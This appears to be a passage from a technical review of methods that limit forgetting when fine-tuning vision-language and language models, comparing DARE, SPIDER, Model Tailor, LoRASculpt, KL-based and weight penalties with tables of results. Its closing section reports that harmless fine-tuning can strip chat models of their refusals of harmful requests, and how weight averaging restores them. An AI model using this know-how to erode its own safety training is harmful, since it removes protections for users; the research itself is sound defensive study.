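Suppose a neuron has two inputs that usually rise and fall together, so that H has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and fine-tuning changed their weights by 0.4 and 0.2. Dropping the second change raises the loss by 0.02. The formula compensates by increasing the first change by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, to 0.56, which reduces the rise in loss to 0.0072. If the inputs were unrelated, the off-diagonal entries of H would be zero and no compensation would be possible. DARE rescales all the remaining changes by the same factor, regardless of how the inputs are related.

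Zhu and colleagues tested the method on two models. In InstructBLIP they fine-tuned only the connector (288 million weights), and in LLaVA-1.5 they fine-tuned the connector and the last 12 layers of the language model (2.7 billion weights). Each editing method could change 10% of those weights. The source scores below are averages over eight older tasks. The InstructBLIP average mixes CIDEr and accuracy, so the scores aren't comparable across the two models.

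| Method | InstructBLIP, source | InstructBLIP, Flickr30k | LLaVA, source | LLaVA, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 93.6 | 82.8 | 65.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.1 | 101.8 | 54.7 | 77.1 |
| DARE | 85.0 | 101.3 | 64.4 | 25.6 |
| Grafting with a learned mask | 88.2 | 97.9 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Model Tailor | 92.9 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 75.4 |

The paper's abstract reports about 99% of the original performance on old tasks and 97% of the fine-tuned performance on new ones. Neither Flickr30k run reached both figures. InstructBLIP kept 99% of its source score but only 93% of the fine-tuned caption score, while LLaVA kept 98% of the caption score but only 92% of its source score. For InstructBLIP, the compensation step raised the source average from 90.8 to 92.9 and the caption score from 93.2 to 94.4.

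### Are edits after training sensitive to the size of the change?

The SPIDER paper attributes unstable results from DARE and Model Tailor largely to the scale of the delta, but its tables don't show this. Across both models and all tasks, every average score for DARE is within 2.2 points of the score for ordinary fine-tuning, as the expectation argument predicts. The tables also contain no delta sizes to compare with the scores, and the main text does not state DARE's drop rate.

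Zhu and colleagues' results fit the claim better. DARE kept nearly all of InstructBLIP's new captioning skill but only a third of LLaVA's score, and LLaVA's fine-tuning had changed nine times as many weights. But if LLaVA's loss came only from too much random error, its old skills should have suffered too, and they recovered almost completely. Dropping some of the weight changes without rescaling the rest would produce this pattern.

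Low-rank adapters make it possible to vary the size of the update more systematically, through the rank, which is the width of the two thin matrices. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASculpt*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on IconQA with adapters of three ranks. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 61.1 on the source tasks and 23.2 on IconQA. After it, the source and target scores were:

| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
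|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 52.8 / 84.1 | 44.8 / 82.5 | 5.1 / 37.2 |
| L2 penalty | 51.0 / 84.7 | 22.7 / 82.4 | 21.7 / 81.8 |
| DARE | 52.5 / 84.2 | 43.7 / 82.3 | 27.6 / 78.6 |
| Model Tailor | 54.2 / 83.3 | 51.0 / 81.8 | 46.8 / 77.3 |
| LoRASculpt | 55.2 / 85.0 | 56.1 / 85.3 | 55.3 / 84.7 |

DARE again followed the ordinary adapter closely at ranks 16 and 32. Model Tailor recovered more source performance as the forgetting grew worse, but its scores on both source and target tasks fell as the rank increased. The runs at rank 64 may have been unstable. The ordinary adapter's IconQA score collapsed to 37.2 there, while DARE's was 78.6, and randomly dropping weight changes should not restore a skill that training has destroyed.

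Training the connector caused most of the collapse. In this experiment, Liang and colleagues trained all of the connector's weights and put adapters only in the language model. When they froze the connector instead, the rank-64 adapter scored 50.8 on the source tasks and 84.6 on IconQA. A repair that edits only the language model would miss this damage. If the Model Tailor baseline in the SPIDER comparison did not edit the connector, that might explain why it recovered nothing on Flickr30k, while Zhu and colleagues' version recovered more than five points on LLaVA.

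The number of trained layers also matters. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) compared grafting, DARE, Model Tailor and SPIDER on LLaVA-1.5 and the two-billion-weight NVILA-Lite, both fine-tuned to recognise the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The methods that edit finished weights got rapidly worse once fine-tuning reached the earlier layers of the language model. Methods that restrict which weights change during training were more stable. This result supports the claim about the extent of the change, although training more layers alters both the length of the delta and the parts of the model it affects. The result also makes the SPIDER comparison less informative for a developer who trains more than two layers.

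### How SPIDER estimates the gap and chooses weights

SPIDER needs no pretraining data. It takes the magnitude of a pretrained weight, |w0|, as its importance to old knowledge, and the magnitude of the gradient during fine-tuning, |g|, as its importance to the new task. To measure the gap, Huang and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between these two lists and compute

discrepancy = 1/cos²(|w0|, |g|)

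The discrepancy is 1 if the weights' magnitudes are proportional to their gradients. For two weights with magnitudes (3, 1) and gradients (1, 3), the cosine is 6/10 and the discrepancy is 2.8. For VILA and LLaVA, the discrepancy was higher on Flickr30k, which was not in their training data, than on OKVQA, which was.

A higher discrepancy does not necessarily mean that the new task relies on different weights. If weights and gradients are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the cosine is 2/π, or 0.64, and the discrepancy is about 2.5. Gradients concentrated in fewer weights would raise the discrepancy further, even if those weights were no more or less important to old knowledge than the rest. Flickr30k and OKVQA also differ in output length as well as familiarity, since Flickr30k requires full captions and OKVQA requires answers of a word or two.

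To build its mask, SPIDER standardises each list by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then applies the sigmoid function. This gives every weight an old-knowledge score I and a new-task score G, both between 0 and 1. The gradients of single batches are noisy, so the method accumulates them over training. A weight may change only if G is greater than I. Its mask value is then

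M = G/(G + I)

divided by the average value for all the selected weights and capped at 1. After each training step, the weight becomes

w ← Mw + (1 − M)w0

Weights with M = 0 go back to their pretrained values, and a weight with M between 0 and 1 goes part of the way back at every step. Suppose G is just greater than I, so that M is 0.5 before rescaling, and the average is 0.6. The mask value is then 5/6. If the optimiser moves the weight by a distance s at each step, the weight ends up at most 5s from w0, however long training lasts. SPIDER therefore combines a mask with a strong pull towards w0 on many of the weights it lets move.

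Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on VILA. The scores are again source and target.

| Weights allowed to change | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47.0 / 66.7 | 48.2 / 102.1 |
| A random half | 51.7 / 70.2 | 50.2 / 106.2 |
| The half with the smallest magnitudes | 52.5 / 70.3 | 51.1 / 106.1 |
| The half with the largest gradients | 47.0 / 67.6 | 48.0 / 105.3 |
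| Those with G greater than I | 52.7 / 73.4 | 51.7 / 111.3 |
| Those with G greater than I, with partial resets | 55.4 / 83.5 | 55.9 / 122.7 |

Protecting the largest weights preserved less than one point more source performance than protecting a random half. Comparing the two importance scores improved the captions, but the partial resets helped most, adding 10 and 11 points to the target scores. Huang and colleagues did not test the same resets on a random half of the weights, so most of SPIDER's success could come from pulling weights towards w0 rather than from how it estimates their importance.

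### Is a large weight an important one?

Forgetting-aware pruning, the method that Huang, Cheng and Wang proposed for text-only models, rests on nearly the opposite assumption. They argue that a change does more harm when it is large relative to the pretrained weight. Like DARE, the method edits a finished delta and needs only the two sets of weights. It gives each entry the score

score = |δ| − average|w0| × |δ|/|w0|

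where the average covers the weights in the same matrix, and keeps the 10% of entries with the highest scores. The formula simplifies to

score = |δ| × (1 − average|w0|/|w0|)

so the score is negative for every weight that is smaller than average. Suppose the average magnitude is 0.01. A change of 0.0002 scores 0.0001 if the pretrained weight is 0.02, and −0.0002 if it is 0.005. In a bell curve centred on zero, about 42% of the weights have more than the average magnitude, which is plenty to fill the 10%. Forgetting-aware pruning would then change only large weights. SPIDER mostly protects large weights and lets small ones change.

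Both methods reduced forgetting in their own tests. These are results for Llama3-8B, with the average of four general tests before the slash and the new task's score after it:

| Method | RTE | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.620 / 0.819 | 0.620 / 0.552 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.140 / 0.890 | 0.450 / 0.636 |
| L1 penalty | 0.562 / 0.843 | 0.583 / 0.606 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.433 / 0.889 | 0.538 / 0.647 |
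| Low-rank adapter | 0.620 / 0.866 | 0.565 / 0.640 |
| Keeping the largest 10% of changes | 0.465 / 0.901 | 0.419 / 0.633 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 0.624 / 0.897 | 0.617 / 0.643 |

Keeping the largest changes preserved the new skills but left much of the forgetting. Forgetting-aware pruning removed nearly all of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new tasks. It also helped adapters, where it had to remove much less. After an adapter had learned MedQA, removing the 3% of entries with the lowest pruning scores raised the general average from 0.565 to 0.615 and lowered the MedQA score from 0.640 to 0.632. These entries are large changes to very small weights, so the result suggests that such changes cause a disproportionate share of the forgetting. A comparison with removing a random 3% would make the evidence stronger.

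A more direct test of the relative-change idea is hard to interpret. Huang, Cheng and Wang kept either the entries with the largest relative changes or those with the largest absolute changes, and found more forgetting when they selected by relative change. When they kept half of the delta from the Winogrande task, the general average was 0.355 for relative change and 0.577 for absolute change. But the paper reports conflicting figures for selection by absolute change. With 90% of the WikiQA delta removed, the general average is 0.621 in one comparison and 0.129 in another.

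Liang and colleagues, like SPIDER, assume that large weights need the most protection. Their method, LoRASculpt, sets 90% of the entries in each of an adapter's thin matrices to zero early in training. If the matrices have rank r and each keeps a share s of its entries, the expected share of non-zero entries in their product is at most

1 − (1 − s²)^r

With s = 0.1, the merged update changes only 15% of the pretrained weights at rank 16 and 28% at rank 32. A penalty then discourages changes to large pretrained weights. At rank 32 on IconQA, pruning the adapter raised the source score from 44.8 to 54.7, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.1. On COCO the penalty added only 0.3 points. In the SPIDER experiments too, using information about which weights were large added about a point.

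The approximation behind Model-Dowser offers a reason why magnitude tells us so little. If one weight changes by ΔW, the model's output shifts by roughly

‖J‖ × |ΔW| × |h|

where h is the input that the weight multiplies and J describes how strongly the model's output responds to the neuron that receives it. The pretrained weight itself does not appear. A change of 0.001 has the same immediate effect on a large weight as on a small one if h and J are the same. Hwang and colleagues bring the weight back in by using its magnitude as a stand-in for the size of a future change. That is a questionable choice, because Adam moves weights by similar amounts whatever their size.

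The method scores each weight by the product ‖J‖ × |w0| × |h| and freezes the weights with the highest scores. It estimates h and J without pretraining data by having the model generate its own prompts, starting from random tokens. Computing J exactly would take one backward pass for each output number, so the method multiplies the outputs by random signs, adds them up and takes the gradient of the sum. The square of this gradient equals ‖J‖² on average, because the terms that mix different outputs cancel. Unlike a ranking by magnitude alone, the score can separate two weights of equal magnitude, because it includes their inputs (h) and sensitivities (J).

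### What makes the gap large

Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger task gap makes it harder to do well on both the new and the old tasks. They summarize performance with the percentage change in the harmonic mean of source and target performance after fine-tuning, added up over two tasks, but this is a poor measure of the difficulty. For VILA, the sum is −21.6% for the captioning tasks and +81.1% for the question tasks. The positive sum comes entirely from IconQA, which contributes +86.5% because the pretrained model scored only 19.9 on it. Yet IconQA also caused the most forgetting, a loss of 20 source points, compared with 9 to 14 for the other tasks.

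A pretrained model's score on the new task is an unreliable measure of the gap because it depends heavily on the test. For LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr30k, the SPIDER paper reports a score of 25.3, while Zhu and colleagues report 3.5. On COCO captions, the SPIDER paper reports 110.5 and Liang and colleagues report 40.4. On OKVQA, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a new task, LLaVA scored 0.14 in their test and 58.0 in the SPIDER tests. The pretrained model is the same, so the prompt or the scoring must account for differences this large. A low score can mean that the model doesn't know the answers, or only that it gives them in the wrong form.

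The form of the answers may affect forgetting more than the subject does. For a benchmark in their 2025 survey, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the language layers of LLaVA-OV, a newer model. Training on IconQA lowered its source performance by 57% on average, and training on ultrasound images of fetal hearts lowered it by 44%. Training on questions about pathology slides lowered it by only 20% to 22%, although diseased tissue is surely further from everyday photographs than IconQA's drawings are. The answers in the IconQA and ultrasound datasets are option letters, while the pathology answers are words or short phrases, like those in most of the source tests. ScienceQA's answers are also letters, yet training on it caused the least forgetting in VILA, perhaps because VILA already scored 69.9 on it before fine-tuning.

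The subject seems to affect which parts of the model need to change. In the survey's benchmark, training the connector helped with pathology slides and aerial photographs, while freezing it was often better for ScienceQA. Training only the two layers nearest the input caused less forgetting on IconQA (a 2% loss) than training only the last two (5%). The SPIDER comparison used the last two layers.

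Training settings can affect the loss of source performance more than the task does. In the survey, a low-rank adapter trained on IconQA at a learning rate of 0.00001 lost 0.4% of source performance. Liang and colleagues trained adapters on the same task at 0.0002, with an older LLaVA and a trainable connector. Their adapters lost 14% at rank 16 and 92% at rank 64.

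## Whether distance in weights predicts forgetting

Most methods for limiting forgetting keep the delta short or sparse, on the assumption that smaller changes to the weights do less damage. The comparisons of multimodal models do not test this because they do not report delta lengths. Other researchers have compared how much models forgot with how far their weights moved or how much their outputs changed.

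### Measuring a change in outputs

The usual measure of a change in outputs is KL divergence. If the pretrained model gives answer y the probability p0(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it p1(y), the divergence is

KL(p0‖p1) = Σ p0(y) × ln[p0(y)/p1(y)]

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the pretrained model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

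0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Swapping the two models gives 0.37. Forward KL here means the version with the pretrained model first, and reverse KL means the other. Forward KL rises steeply when the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to an answer that used to be likely. If the probability of "no" falls further, to 0.01, forward KL rises to 1.61 but reverse KL only to 0.64.

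Two weight changes of equal length can have very different effects on the outputs. Suppose a model has two weights, both zero. It multiplies each weight by an input, adds the products, and turns the sum into the probability of "yes" with the sigmoid function. For the input (5, 5), the weight change (0.2, 0.2) raises the sum from 0 to 2 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, which gives a forward KL of 0.43. The change (0.2, −0.2) has the same L2 length, 0.28, but leaves the sum at 0, so the forward KL is zero. For the input (5, −5), the two effects are swapped.

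A delta's length does limit the damage it can do. For either input, a change of L2 length d can move the sum by at most about 7.1d, so a short enough delta is safe on both. Shrinking a given delta also reliably reduces its effect. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length, so averaging w0 and w1 with α = 0.5 cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Length is less reliable for comparing deltas that point in different directions, as those from different training methods usually do.

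### Which measures predict forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at the same score on the new task. On six unrelated tests, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the supervised models lost more as they got better at the new task.

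Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more runs to find out which measure of change best predicted forgetting, so they switched to a three-layer network. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get odd or even right, so any of the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counted as correct for an image of a 4.

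This allows equally accurate networks to have very different outputs. Suppose the pretrained network spreads its probability evenly over the five even labels when shown an even digit. A fine-tuned network that gives label 0 a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01 is just as accurate, but the forward KL between them is 2.1. One set of supervised runs pushed the network towards such outputs by labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning rewards all the correct labels equally, so the reward does not push the network towards 0.

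They collected about 500 results for each of five training methods, including results from versions saved partway through a run. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs | Reverse KL | 0.93 |
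| Outputs | Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Outputs | L2 distance between the probabilities | 0.56 |
| Internal signals | L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights | L2 length, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights | Spectral norm (the most the change can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Weights | L1 length | 0.34 |

The output measures used only images of digits, yet forward KL predicted the loss on clothing almost perfectly. The Fisher-weighted length did much worse, even though its Fisher weights came from the clothing images. The L2 distance between probabilities did no better than the Fisher-weighted length, so measuring outputs does not by itself guarantee a good prediction. The table omits the plain L2 length, which is the distance that L2-SP penalises.

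All of these figures come from the small network. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence but no R² for the weight measures, so the size of KL's advantage there remains unknown. They do write that weight changes did not track forgetting consistently in any of their experiments.

They also changed the divergence deliberately. For each digit, they took the pretrained network's own probabilities, removed the wrong labels and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. No other fully correct set of probabilities is closer to the pretrained network in KL divergence. Supervised training on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it too comes from the small network. The researchers do not know why a shift in outputs on the new task should damage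 old skills.

### A weaker link in other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but KL divergence was a much poorer predictor in their experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. Their supervised runs used correct answers either from the model itself before training or from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. For two small models, they estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell gives the average number of points lost on the other tests, then the KL divergence:

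| Model and new task | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
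| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The correlation is this low partly because the divergences on Countdown are far larger than those on the other tasks, but taking the logarithm of every divergence raises it only to about 0.6.

Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six rows. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six. Qwen lost 14 points on MMLU at a KL of 3.0, while a KL of 25.0 came with a loss of only 3 points on IFEval. Estimates from 100 examples are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. KL divergence may be useful for comparing runs on the same task but not across tasks.

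The results for models trained on their own answers also complicate the explanation in *RL's Razor*. A model's own correct answers should be the targets closest to it in KL divergence, yet Llama lost 34.6 points after training on them. It saw at most five sampled answers per question, over two passes at a high learning rate. It probably fitted those answers too closely. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. Removing the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model keeps learning from its own current answers.

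### Studies that favour short distances

In some experiments, models that stay closer to their starting weights also forget less. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, fine-tuned small language models on questions from five fields, such as law and science. Their method rewrites the training answers in a style closer to the model's own and adds an output penalty. With this method, SmolLM3-3B's average relative distance from its starting weights was 0.0458, compared with 0.0524 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its average IFEval score was 31.4, compared with 24.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.2 before training. It also learned more about the new fields than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

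This comparison covers one model and two training methods that differ in data and loss. The output penalty may have reduced forgetting and shortened the delta as a side effect. A 13% difference in distance is unlikely to have prevented almost all of the damage by itself.

In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) theoretically analyze a linear model that learns two tasks in turn, and compare training all the weights with freezing most of them. In this model, freezing causes less forgetting when the best weights for the two tasks are close together. Their experiments on image classifiers showed a small effect of this kind. When the tasks shared some categories, forgetting was 20.8 points with most weights frozen and 22.5 with all weights trained. When they corrupted images to make the tasks less alike, forgetting was 24.0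 points with most weights frozen and 23.2 with all weights trained.

In He, Bai and Yang's linear model, forgetting is the increase in squared distance from the first task's best weights. This measure is correct if the inputs are independent and vary equally, because every direction in weight space then matters equally to the outputs. The two-weight example does not meet that condition, since its two inputs always have the same size. Real networks do not meet it either. The image experiments also do not isolate the effect of distance, because they do not report how far the weights moved, and a few trainable weights may have to move further than many would.

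### Forgetting in a few output directions

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, offer an explanation for why weight penalties can miss the harmful changes. Let J_A be a table of how strongly each output on the old task responds to each weight, J_B the same table for the new task, and r the model's errors on the new task before fine-tuning. If outputs respond linearly to the weights, training with a squared-error loss and an L2-SP penalty of strength μ changes the old outputs by

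−J_A J_Bᵀ (J_B J_Bᵀ + μI)⁻¹ r

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns and I is the identity matrix. This is the many-weight counterpart of the fraction h/(h + μ) from the parabola calculation, and here too the penalty takes no account of what matters to the old task. For small image classifiers, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

Hidekel and Raviv then split the change in old outputs into independent patterns, each a combination of changes across many images and output scores. Between one and six patterns made up 50% to 90% of the squared change. For handwritten digits, one pattern made up 78%. When they replaced the new task's errors with random numbers, it took 52 patterns to make up half of the squared change. The number of patterns that make up most of the change therefore depends on the new task as well as on the network.

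One experiment tested whether a penalty could protect the most vulnerable patterns. It measured the squared change inside and outside the ten main patterns in a network trained on one pair of digit tasks.

| Penalty | Change in the ten patterns | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177,000 | 5,000 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 85,000 | 2,800 |
| Penalty on the ten patterns | 25 | 820 |

Elastic weight consolidation roughly halved both kinds of change but gave the vulnerable patterns no extra protection. It had picked the right weights, since its Fisher values agreed closely with each weight's influence on the ten patterns (cosine similarity 0.94), but it does not account for how changes to different weights combine. In the two-weight example, both weights have the same Fisher value for the input (5, 5), so the penalty is the same for a change of (0.2, 0.2), which alters the output,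 and (0.2, −0.2), which does not. A penalty on changes in the output would apply only to the first.

Output penalties reduced forgetting far more than elastic weight consolidation when a network learned five digit tasks in a row with one shared output layer. Average forgetting was 99.6 points without a penalty, 99.5 with elastic weight consolidation, 23.9 with a general output penalty and 11.3 with the penalty on the main patterns. But this setup puts weight penalties at a particular disadvantage, because training on each new task lowers the scores of all the old labels. When each task had its own output layer, networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, forgot less with elastic weight consolidation than with either output penalty.

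The advantage of targeting a few patterns may also disappear in language models, because in the linear theory the number of vulnerable patterns grows with the number of outputs. The targeted and general output penalties already performed equally well with 100 image categories, and a language model has far more outputs, one for every token in its vocabulary.

### Weight and output penalties on factual knowledge

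Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared the two kinds of penalty on a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these questions peaked at about 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell as it learned the new facts.

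Their output penalty compares the model with a teacher, a frozen copy saved after one pass through the familiar questions. For every token of the training text, the loss includes the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of the model being trained. The L2 penalty also pulls the weights towards an early snapshot instead of w0.

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
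| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| L2 penalty | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Low-rank adapter | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Output penalty | 90.8 | 93.4 |

A much stronger weight penalty did not close the gap. With it, elastic weight consolidation preserved 86.9% of the old facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The comparison is not entirely fair to this method, which had to estimate each weight's importance from the familiar training questions because the pretraining data were unavailable.

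Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to overlap between new and old facts. They taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with random codes lowered it by at most 4. Before training, the realistic names produced internal signals much closer to those for real cities than the random codes did.

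They explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a key, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and a weight matrix converts the key into scores for possible answers. Learning a new fact with key k adds a matrix proportional to

(direction of the new answer − average direction of the predicted answers) × kᵀ

The effect on an old fact with key k′ is proportional to k · k′. If k is (1, 0), an old fact with key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the push towards the new answer, while one with key (0, 1) receives none. The length of the weight change doesn't depend on k′, so an L2 penalty can't distinguish an update that disturbs many old facts from one that disturbs none.

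In a test with 10,000 invented places, an L2 penalty left forgetting near 10 points, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. An output penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, forgetting stayed near 10, so the penalty needs to protect the model's choice among plausible answers.

### Costs and unprotected inputs

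An output penalty requires the teacher to process every training batch. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the teacher adds roughly a third to the computation of a training step. L2-SP added less than 1% in its original tests. If the training text is fixed, a developer can run the teacher once and store its most probable tokens. That doesn't work for methods such as RAFT, in which the model generates new answers during training and the teacher scores them.

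Output penalties also need tuning. In the RAFT experiments with a fixed penalty, raising its strength from 0.1 to 1 increased SmolLM3's score on a general question-answering test from 57.5 to 64.5 but lowered its accuracy in the new field from 16.7 to 15.0. In the experiments on factual knowledge, using the pretrained model as the teacher slowed learning, and it preserved fewer old facts than using a copy that had already learned the question format.

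The more serious limitation is that an output penalty directly protects only the inputs it is computed on. In the two-weight example, a penalty computed on (5, 5) doesn't prevent the change (0.2, −0.2), which alters the output for (5, −5). Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts about the same kinds of relation as the training questions, so their results don't show that the penalty would also preserve coding or refusals. Protecting those directly requires computing the penalty on suitable prompts as well, which brings back the need for reference data. The amount of data also affects the result. With the general output penalty that Hidekel and Raviv tested on digits, storing 200 old examples instead of 20 raised accuracy from 67% to 92%.

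Methods that act on weights need no reference inputs, and a small enough change in the weights protects even skills that nobody thought to test. Averaging and most pruning methods can also be applied after training, when it is too late to add a penalty. Restricting which weights change can also reduce forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only Qwen's attention weights on 15,000 general instructions, the model ended with 86.0% accuracy on old facts, compared with 85.2% for the output penalty and 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, although it followed instructions somewhat less well. In their experiment with new facts, the model learned almost none of them under the same restriction.

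Keeping the weights close to w0 can also mean that the model learns very little. Li, Shi and colleagues tested forgetting-aware pruning, which keeps a tenth of a finished delta. On Llama-3.2-3B, the pruned model matched the original model's IFEval score of 51.2, but its accuracy in the new fields averaged 7.3%, the same as before fine-tuning.

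## What the methods do to safety training and hidden traits

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Keeping the model close to the released weights w0 is therefore also a safety measure, at least if w0 is safe.

### How quickly refusals disappear

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models that had refused almost every harmful request. After 100 harmless training examples, the rate of harmful answers rose to as much as 85.7%. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

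The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues decoded one model's internal signals layer by layer, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose towards the output, but those of words that begin a compliant answer rose higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. A few safety examples also restored refusals.

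Guo and colleagues also used Fisher information to measure how sensitive each skill is to weight changes. In one feed-forward matrix of the last layer, fine-tuning raised the highest sensitivity 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. A weight change small enough to leave knowledge nearly intact can therefore still break refusals.

The damage varies widely. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a library that re-implements many published repairs and tests them in the same way. They trained adapters on harmless data for one pass and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rate before training and the change in percentage points.

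| Model | Before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code almost eliminated refusals in one Llama model but left Qwen's unchanged, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of the risk. One safety test is also not enough, because after medical training the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

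### Averaging to restore refusals

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied the WiSE-FT formula to chat models. They trained low-rank adapters on four harmless tasks, averaged the result with w0, and had a classifier judge the models' answers to harmful instructions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 such instructions:

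| Task | Task score: released, fine-tuned, averaged | Harmful answers (%): released, fine-tuned, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3, 67.8, 69.2 | 1.2, 12.4, 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4, 57.1, 57.4 | 1.2, 38.9, 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6, 74.2, 75.3 | 1.2, 11.7, 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 89.8, 89.9, 92.7 | 1.2, 3.5, 2.4 |

For one model, averaging reduced harmful answers on every task and slightly improved the task scores. The benefit was smaller for the other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had lost less of their tendency to refuse. Averaging lowered the rate of harmful answers in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and raised the task score in nine.

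Farn and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient by the score on the new task, without looking at safety. This worked well for the medical adviser in the table, but partly by luck. When they used DARE before averaging, the model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the instructions instead of 4.1%, although its task score was almost the same (57.6 against 57.4). With the same mixing coefficient, DARE should on average behave like plain averaging, so the search probably gave the fine-tuned weights a larger share when DARE was used. As in the experiment on birds, the score on the new task was nearly the same for a good coefficient and a bad one.

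They also compared averaging with weight decay, which, when applied to an adapter, pulls the model's weights towards w0. Weight decay left the medical adviser's rate at 32.2%. But this is not a serious test of a distance penalty, because at their learning rate of 0.0001 and strongest decay setting of 0.5, weight decay shrinks an adapter's matrices by at most about 2.5% over 500 training steps.

### Adding a safety vector

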